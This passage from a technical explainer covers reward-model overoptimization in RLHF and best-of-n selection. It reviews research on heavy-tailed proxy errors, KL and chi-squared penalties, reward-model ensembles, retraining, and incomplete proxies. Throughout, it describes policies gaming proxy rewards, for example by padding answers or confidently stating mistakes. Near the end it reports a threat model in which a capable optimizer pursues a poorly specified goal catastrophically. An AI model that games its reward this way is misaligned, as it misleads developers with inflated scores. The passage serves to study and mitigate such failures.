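Errors that are independent of V can't cause a fall under the tilted policy. The factor e^(λ(V+X)) splits into e^(λV) times e^(λX), so V and X remain independent at every λ. The covariance of V with V + X is then the variance of V, which is never negative. This argument holds only if Z(λ) is finite, and heavy-tailed errors make it infinite.

Selecting by threshold or by best-of-n is different, because independent errors can then reverse the gains. Imagine that a response must score above some threshold. One with a true reward of 1 needs one unit less luck than one with a true reward of 0, and the value of that head start depends on the tail of the errors:

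- With normal errors of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 10, the better response is almost 15,000 times as likely to pass. The ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises.
- With exponential errors averaging 1, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass, however high the threshold. This produces the plateau that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found.
- With power-law errors, where the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, it is 1.4 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10 and only 1.03 times at 100.

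In the power-law case, responses with very high scores are ordinary responses with enormous errors. Strict selection is then almost the same as choosing at random, so average true reward returns to its starting value. It can't go lower, because higher true reward never makes a response less likely to be selected, although the advantage it gives shrinks as selection gets stricter. Best-of-n has the same lower limit whenever errors are independent of true reward.

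El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot this case for a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, average quality rises, then drops sharply to its value without selection. For power-law errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates as a rough limit, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true quality. Under this limit, a developer with a correlation of 0.99 could keep as few as the top 14% of candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

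The result also depends on the tail of true reward. If true reward and the proxy's error both follow power laws and true reward has the heavier tail, an extremely high proxy score usually reflects extremely high true reward, so selecting on the proxy still works very well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors, whose tails are heavy but thinner than any power law. In their numerical results, quality rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they doubted that the computation was reliable. Any such recovery must be temporary, because average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a broad class of heavy-tailed independent errors, including log-normal ones, provided that true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. They also prove that if the errors instead have tails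 thinner than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't stop heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

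They construct such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the total probability of responses above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses each score more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. If the tail is exponential, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays substantial however high t is. If the tail is heavy, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, and the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

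For example, let c be 10 and t a million. If p = 1/t³, adding 10 points to the average score takes about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where p = e^(−t), it takes about 10 nats.

The construction works for language models because a policy can assign any probabilities to complete responses. A policy this close to the reference policy behaves almost identically to it, so the average true reward hardly changes if true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart".

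When a quantity has light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far its average can move. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises average true reward without limit. This agrees with the covariance rule, which gives a slope of Var(V) when the errors are independent.

The heavy-tail result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could still improve true reward. They note that a bounded reward function prevents the problem but can create another. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

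To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and its scores were approximately normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but compatible with light tails.

Random samples seldom include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain only about 0.02 points of average score, far less than ordinary selection would gain at the same distance. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out a string with a much more extreme score.

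If these reward models are typical, neither heavy tails nor light-tailed independent errors explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true reward. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Errors that are larger on poor responses

Even normal noise can make true reward fall if the noise's spread depends on the true reward. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy adds normal noise that averages zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones.

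Without selection, average true reward is 0. Accepting only scores above 1 keeps about a third of the responses and raises the average to 0.52. At a threshold of 3, equal numbers of good and bad responses pass, so the average is 0 again. About one response in 265 passes a threshold of 4, and among these, bad responses outnumber good ones by more than four to one and the average is −0.64. Heavy-tailed independent errors could have lowered the average to 0 but not below it.

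Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are normal but their size depends on true reward, extremely strict selection ends at whichever level of true reward has the noisiest scores. Greater noise eventually outweighs any advantage in true reward because its effect on the log-odds of reaching a score s grows as s², while the effect of the advantage grows only as s. In some simulations where noise was largest on poor responses, best-of-n ended up worse than a random choice, even with a proxy that ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

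In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy adds normal noise of variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly right otherwise. As the proxy score required for selection rises, average true reward climbs to about 0.74, drops to about 0.32, and then slowly rises toward 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the noisy responses with true reward near 1 need the least noise to pass the threshold, so they eventually make up most of the selected responses. With either limit, average true reward stays bounded, whereas it would grow indefinitely if the noise were independent of true reward.

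El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting on a proxy can cause harm even when its errors have the same average and variance at every level of true reward. In their worst case, the errors average zero but have slightly thicker tails where true reward is worse, and average true reward falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The usual checks for bias and precision would not detect this problem.

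*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, classifies the outcomes by where true reward ends up under extreme selection:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays correlated with true reward among the selected candidates, and true reward reaches its maximum.
- Benign: that correlation fades to zero, but true reward still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: true reward stays below its maximum.
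- Strong: true reward goes to its minimum.

These labels describe where real performance ends up. "Weak" covers both a plateau at the peak and a fall back to the starting average, which wipes out all the gains.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first consider a true reward and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. Among candidates scoring above a high threshold m, average true reward is approximately

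m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

The numerator is the covariance between true reward and the proxy. With jointly normal errors, true reward rises throughout selection if this covariance starts positive and falls throughout if it starts negative, so it can't rise and then fall. The covariance is always positive when true reward varies more than the error does, and true reward then keeps rising. A weakening correlation between the proxy and true reward among top candidates therefore doesn't prove that further selection is useless.

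Their example of the strong case has a true reward that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and an error that tends to be larger when true reward is smaller. The chance of an error above x is

exp(−V·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. A huge error is plausible only if V is close to zero. Candidates above a high threshold m have an average true reward of about (η/m)^(b−1), which goes to zero, the lowest value possible. With η = 1 and b = 3, the average at a threshold of 20 is about 0.0025.

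The formula implies that true reward eventually falls faster with lighter tails because it measures optimization by the proxy score instead of by how many candidates the developer rejects. With lighter tails, fewer candidates pass a given threshold. Under very strict selection, the fraction that passes is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so average true reward roughly equals the fraction selected, whatever the tail. The faster fall therefore need not contradict the results for independent errors.

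### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state that under best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once. The shape depends on whether true reward increases or decreases with rank at the bottom and at the top of the proxy's ranking.

A small example shows that the claim is too broad. Suppose half of the responses are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). The proxy equals true reward, except that a random 1% of responses get 5 extra points. Ordinary bad responses therefore rank lowest, followed by ordinary good ones, bad ones with the extra points, and good ones with the extra points. Under best-of-n, average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.96 at 7 samples, falls to 0.75 at around 140 samples, and then rises toward 1. The curve changes direction twice even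 though the errors are bounded and independent of quality.

Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition. The best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than a plot of average true reward against the proxy's rank does. The curve is therefore guaranteed to turn at most once, as in Khalaf and colleagues' result, if the plot turns at most once. This is the case when quality rises through most of the ranking and drops near the top. Khalaf and colleagues use the word "inevitability" for their theorem, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that their own account includes steady improvement, so the word needs qualifying.

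### Stopping at the peak

If there is only one peak, a developer can find it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the point where further optimization stops helping.

HedgeTune can tune best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. For best-of-n, it chooses n. Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but picks one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·proxy), so the developer can draw many samples and still select only weakly. True reward peaks at the λ where its covariance with the proxy's rank is zero. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. With scores converted to ranks, it closely approximates the tilted policy. At the same average proxy score, its KL divergence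 is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted policy's.

The researchers first tested hedging on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had deliberately reversed at the top of its range. When the reversal affected the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to generate 12,600 responses to each prompt. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In the runs where overoptimization appeared, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting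 was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

But hedging requires true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, for instance from a stronger but more expensive model. The setting is only as good as those rewards, and it applies to the prompts and policy in the sample.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to set the strength of selection for each prompt without using true rewards, by estimating how heavy the tail of the proxy's scores is. The examples above suggest a limit to this approach, since the decline can depend on which responses have the large errors, and that can't be determined from the scores alone. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare the method directly with theirs, but they found that a simple measure of the spread among top scores was no better than chance at predicting where limiting n would help.

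### How common a bad top end is

Gui and colleagues looked for these failures in public data with known correct answers. They tested each of 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of the proxy's ranking were at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were in programming.

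One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at two samples and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32 samples. Three others, including Starling-7B, made the results worse from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. Starling-7B is apparently the reward model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. If so, it illustrates that light-tailed scores don't guarantee a safe proxy.

The researchers also ran best-of-n with up to 256 samples on mathematics problems. They found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models saw both question and answer. When one of the models, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had dropped by 6 points at 256. The clear decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the conversation format, so the missing question can't fully explain it.

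These results cover much less optimization than Gao's experiments, since 32 samples amount to about 2.5 nats. If only the top-ranked 0.1% of responses are bad, they can change the average result of best-of-32 by at most about 3% of the reward's range, but with 1,000 samples the limit is 63%. A curve that is still rising at 32 samples is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at 1,000.

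## Drifting away from the data the proxy was fitted to

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, most of which the reference policy wrote. Optimization then changes what the policy writes, so the reward model scores responses unlike any in its training data. The patterns it learned may not hold for these responses.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better at any length, even though extra words stop helping beyond some point. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

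### How the covariance turns negative

In a simplified version of the length example, the covariance between proxy and true reward can turn negative even though the proxy stays the same.

Suppose response length follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, and let L be a response's length in standard deviations above the average. True reward is L − L²/6, so extra length helps up to L = 3 and hurts beyond it. A reward model that fits a straight line to these responses awards one point per standard deviation of length. It looks like an excellent proxy because its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with true reward on these responses. Only about one in 740 of them is longer than the optimum, so the data contain little direct evidence that the trend reverses.

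Tilting the policy toward high proxy scores with strength λ moves the average length to λ and leaves the spread unchanged. The covariance becomes 1 − λ/3.

| Average length (λ) | KL divergence (nats) | Responses past the optimum | Covariance | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
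| 4 | 8 | 84% | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 18 | 99.9% | −1 | 0 |

At the start, nearly every response is shorter than the optimum, so the longer of two responses is usually better. At λ = 3, half are too long and the covariance is zero. Beyond that point, most responses are too long, but the proxy still gives the longest ones the highest scores.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain equals d(√2 − d/3), which has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. Extrapolating a single feature too far is therefore enough to produce such a curve, though other causes could too. Gao and colleagues believe that β mostly reflects the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses. If so, β shrinks in larger proxies because they score such responses more accurately.

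Optimizing a misleading feature lowers true reward only if more of that feature does harm or displaces something better. Length, for example, might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that pads its answers then earns a higher score without becoming more informative, and true reward stalls if the padding does neither. Confident tone could easily do harm. If correct answers usually sound more confident, the reward model may learn to reward confidence, and the policy may then learn to state its mistakes confidently too.

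### Why the top scores go to overrated responses

Training keeps a reward model's average error small, but the score for a kind of response that rarely appears in the data can be badly wrong without raising that average much. For example, a proxy could score 99% of the reference policy's responses exactly right and give a perfect score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worthless. Its mean squared error would be only 0.01. If no other response scores as high as 1, best-of-10 would return a worthless response about 10% of the time, best-of-100 about 63%, and best-of-250 about 92%.

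Responses the proxy underrates don't offset the ones it overrates, because they don't get selected. True quality also often has a ceiling, since an answer can't be more than correct. Once a policy's answers are mostly correct, further increases in the score have to come largely from the proxy's errors.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty depends only on how far the probabilities of responses move, so it penalizes a shift toward a rare response equally whether the response is excellent or the proxy overrates it.

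Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The runs followed the same curve, but a stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping training there would have. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

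The tilted policy, which is optimal under a KL penalty, suggests a reason. Changing the penalty's strength only changes λ, which selects a different point on the same curve. In the length example, a well-chosen penalty stops the policy at the peak, but no KL penalty can raise the peak above 1.5.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. They could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

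A penalty is useful even if it only imitates early stopping. To stop early, a developer has to notice when true reward peaks, whereas a suitable penalty can keep the policy near that peak as training continues. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-tuned KL penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain. Heavy-tailed errors would undermine this protection, because a policy could then gain enormous proxy reward while barely increasing its KL divergence.

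KL divergence measures optimization poorly, partly because a policy can increase it through changes unrelated to quality. If the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with a certain greeting, always using that greeting adds 6.9 nats of KL, perhaps without affecting the proxy or the true reward. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. In their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which helps explain why reinforcement learning produces so much more KL than best-of-n.

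### Retraining the reward model

If unfamiliar responses cause the fall, then collecting new labels on the policy's latest responses should delay it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula, R = d(α − β log d). Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

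R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k to the gold reward. With the made-up coefficients used earlier, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold reward with a single reward model peaks at 0.74 when d = 7.4. Splitting the same distance into four stages would add 1.02.

This derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Together, these assumptions imply that the peak would be k times as high and k times as far away, so developers could raise it indefinitely by retraining more often. This is implausible, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

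Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining the proxy. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their proxies had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. With the first proxy, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from the reference policy each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained.

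Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results, but it also gave the reward model more data, which helps in any case. The version that discarded old labels and trained each proxy only on the newest 1,000 comparisons is a cleaner test, because each proxy had no more data than the first. It also prevented the collapse, which supports the idea that it matters which responses the labels cover. However, this version had only four runs, compared with eight for the others.

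Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores during training. The two distributions grew more alike as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the proxy's training data, then diverged again as the responses became less like that data. This happened in every round, as we would expect if the drift were causing the errors.

New labels did not always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Averaging the policy's weights with its earlier ones helped overall but did not fix the worst runs. These results don't directly refute Gao's formula, which assumes short stages that could end before any overoptimization. The most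 successful version also restarted the policy each round, so its distances did not add up across rounds.

### Using disagreement between reward models

New labels are expensive. A cheaper approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The five should give similar scores where the data determine the right one, but these random differences can make their scores diverge on unfamiliar responses.

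The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Averaging still led to overoptimization. Using the lowest score or subtracting the variance eliminated it over this range, and final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

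Under reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced the fall but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing the gain. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a penalty of 0.2, which also removed much of the gain. The cautious rules therefore changed which responses the policy moved toward, rather than only stopping it earlier.

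These results suggest that many harmful errors arise by chance in a particular training run. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In the length example, if five models fit the same straight line, even the lowest of their scores for an absurdly long answer would be far too high. Models with the same data and pretraining are likely to share some errors, which may explain why Coste and colleagues still saw a decline under reinforcement learning.

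### Coverage and chi-squared penalties

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much selection a flawed proxy can support. They compare best-of-n with some better target policy π*, and measure how well the reference policy covers it:

C = E[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ], averaging over responses y drawn from π*.

If the target is the reference policy restricted to its best 10% of responses, then C = 10. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let true reward lie between 0 and 1. Once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most a constant times

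C·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

As n grows, the part of the bound for the risk of never drawing a good response shrinks, while the part for the risk of drawing an overrated one grows. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the bound falls from about 1.0 at 50 samples to 0.31 at 440, then rises back to 1.0 at 10,000. An upper bound alone doesn't prove that performance falls, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as √n·ε.

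A different penalty can provide a better guarantee. The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

χ² = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1, averaging over responses y drawn from π.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). Limiting χ² therefore limits how far optimization can magnify the proxy's errors, even if nobody knows which responses have them.

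KL divergence is much less sensitive to rare responses than χ² divergence because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a policy starts giving a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, its KL divergence rises by only about 0.08 nats, but its χ² divergence rises to about 100.

Under a KL penalty, probabilities grow exponentially with the proxy score, whereas under a χ² penalty they grow only linearly. In the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and a harmful exploit that scores twice as high as the good one, true reward reaches at most 0.17 with a KL penalty, 0.55 with best-of-n and 0.67 with a χ² penalty. It gets that high under the χ² penalty because the exploit's probability grows by only twice the factor that the good response's does. If the χ² penalty is too weak, however, the policy still ends up producing only the exploit.

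Huang and colleagues developed a sampling method that approximates the χ²-penalized policy without retraining the model. They prove that its shortfall is at most a constant times √C·ε when the penalty is well chosen, and that no method can guarantee much better. In the numerical example above, this is about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n at its best. Performance may still drop as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

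The measured benefits are more modest. With a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the χ² method left it roughly unchanged. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The χ² method also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tuned its penalty but kept n at its maximum. Best-of-n might do about as well if n were tuned too.

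Laidlaw and colleagues derive a similar guarantee from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. If a policy improves the proxy by g standard deviations, it improves true reward by at least

( g − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r

standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half of one. A stronger correlation allows the developer to use a weaker penalty.

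In their RLHF experiment, the best χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27), so it isn't good evidence that χ² reaches a higher peak. The χ² penalty does seem easier to tune, because it worked over a wider range of strengths.

In an experiment on managing diabetes, limiting drift in the whole distribution of situations and actions worked better than limiting drift in individual decisions. A simulated controller gave insulin to patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. By giving slightly less insulin each time, a policy could stay close to the starting policy in every decision while the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual decisions brought no clear improvement in true reward, which was about −73,000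 for the starting policy. A χ² penalty on the whole distribution raised it to about −48,000, close to the −43,000 reached by training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network tends to make larger errors on unusual responses, so the paper uses the error to estimate how unfamiliar each response is and subtracts a multiple of it from the proxy score in best-of-n selection.

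The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. The paper describes the penalized curve as rising throughout, but in these averages over three resampled runs, accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak. The penalty still prevented most of the fall, and it also raised the peak, which stopping early could not have done.

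The penalty moved the long, badly formatted wrong solution described earlier from first to 996th out of 1,000. On another problem, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

How the researchers measured unfamiliarity also mattered. When the small network had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 75%. This suggests that the relevant kind of unfamiliarity is in the features the reward model uses to score a response.

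Results on harder tasks complicate this explanation. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K, then applied it to two other benchmarks:

| Accuracy at peak → at 512 samples | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
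| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best on both harder benchmarks. Even on GSM8K, this beat using the reward model alone. Familiarity is apparently a decent proxy for correctness, perhaps because familiar-looking answers follow the required format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from adding a second proxy rather than correcting the first one's errors. The method would also penalize an excellent but unusual answer.

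### How much a proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an extremely capable optimizer. A designer fixes a proxy in advance, and an agent that fully understands its environment then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1.

The agent's performance should be compared with that of an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or the goal. A robot with random control settings, for example, just falls over. It is useless but does little harm, because causing great harm also takes competence. A superintelligent robot with a random goal could rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues assume that most possible outcomes are worth far less to the designer than the present state of affairs, so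 they expect this robot to do much worse than the one with random control settings.

A proxy with too little information about the true goal leads to a similar result. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. If that score carries almost no information about the outcome's true value, the designer can expect little more value than from an attainable outcome picked at random.

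Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the true reward to keep average performance above a safety threshold v. Let q be roughly the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, with an allowance for its variability. For any particular outcome, consider the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and let p be the highest such chance. The proxy then needs at least

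(1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ] bits.

The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can bring about, so the proxy has to rank a safe one at the top of each possible set. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons could not supply enough.

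Limiting the agent's capability can make even a poorly informed proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues start from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and tilt it toward those with higher expected proxy reward, as the tilted policy does with responses. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget and some strength of optimization beat the uninformed policies. The only condition is that some of those policies are sometimes truly better than others. A slight tilt then helps whenever the proxy favours the better ones. The law doesn't guarantee a large gain or a way to find the right strength, and it doesn't apply to every proxy.

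The claim that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information is more doubtful. The 2.3 million bits in the example above is less than 300 kilobytes. By Marklund and colleagues' own analysis, the amount needed depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, it takes about 10 bits to identify a safe one, however long its full description is. They reach much larger figures for a coding agent by suggesting instead that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

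The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Real preferences have far more structure than this, and reward models depend on that structure. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical values, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be just as small, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If similar outcomes can be attainable in different circumstances, a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running" may almost always be within reach, and the required information would then shrink to a few bits.

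They also assume that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the proxy contains no information about the environment except through the true reward. A reward model built on a pretrained language model doesn't fit this description, since it has already learned much from text about the world and what people value. Current policies also don't search every attainable outcome for the best score.

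The assumption that the proxy stays fixed is perhaps the easiest to relax. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning about the designer's preferences as it acts, and ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues offer some small-scale support, since fresh labels prevented the collapse. But the worst of their overoptimized policies did not recover, so the corrections have to come before overoptimization becomes that severe.

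## Diverting a limited budget to what is scored

Real performance can fall even when a proxy accurately measures everything it covers, because the proxy leaves out other things that matter. At first, an optimizer can raise the score by using idle resources, which harms nothing. Once those run out, it can raise the score further only by taking resources from the qualities the proxy leaves out, which then get worse.

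### A model of an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numerical attributes that people care about, each with a minimum value. True reward, which the paper calls utility, increases with every attribute, and so does a cost that must stay within a fixed budget. The proxy increases with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest.

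They first prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that could be spent on a scored attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the optimization would not be finished.

In one example, a system recommends content, and its true reward is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

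Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 while diversity and well-being start at 5. True reward is then 14, and the squares add up to 58, which leaves 42 units of the budget unused. The table shows what happens if the optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally and wastes nothing.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Budget used | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
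| 2 | 5 | 58 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 82 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 100 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True reward rises to 20, the most this budget allows, while the optimizer is using idle resources. After that, the optimizer can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing diversity and well-being, and true reward falls almost to where it started. The fall is steepest at the end, where true reward drops by 1.9 points as the proxy score gains its last 0.14 points.

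The trade gets worse because each further unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on it, which in this example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. When all four attributes are at 5, a little more budget adds the same true reward whichever attribute it goes to. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, extra budget adds true reward at a rate of 0.07 per unit if spent on revenue and 0.5 if spent on diversity.

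True reward doesn't always peak when the budget runs out. If diversity and well-being had started at 6, true reward would have been about 19.5 at that point. Moving some resources away from them would then have raised true reward to 20 before it began to fall.

### What turns a plateau into a fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, for any level of true reward, the set of states within the budget that reach it is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its edges and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change of any kind leads to a state that either exceeds the budget or has low true reward.

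If the condition holds for every level, then fully optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes true reward below any level we choose, provided that an unscored attribute can fall far enough. Among the states whose true reward reaches the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unscored attribute in that state and using the freed budget to raise a scored one gives an even higher proxy score, so the optimizer ends up in a state where true reward is below the level. If the condition fails, this result is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

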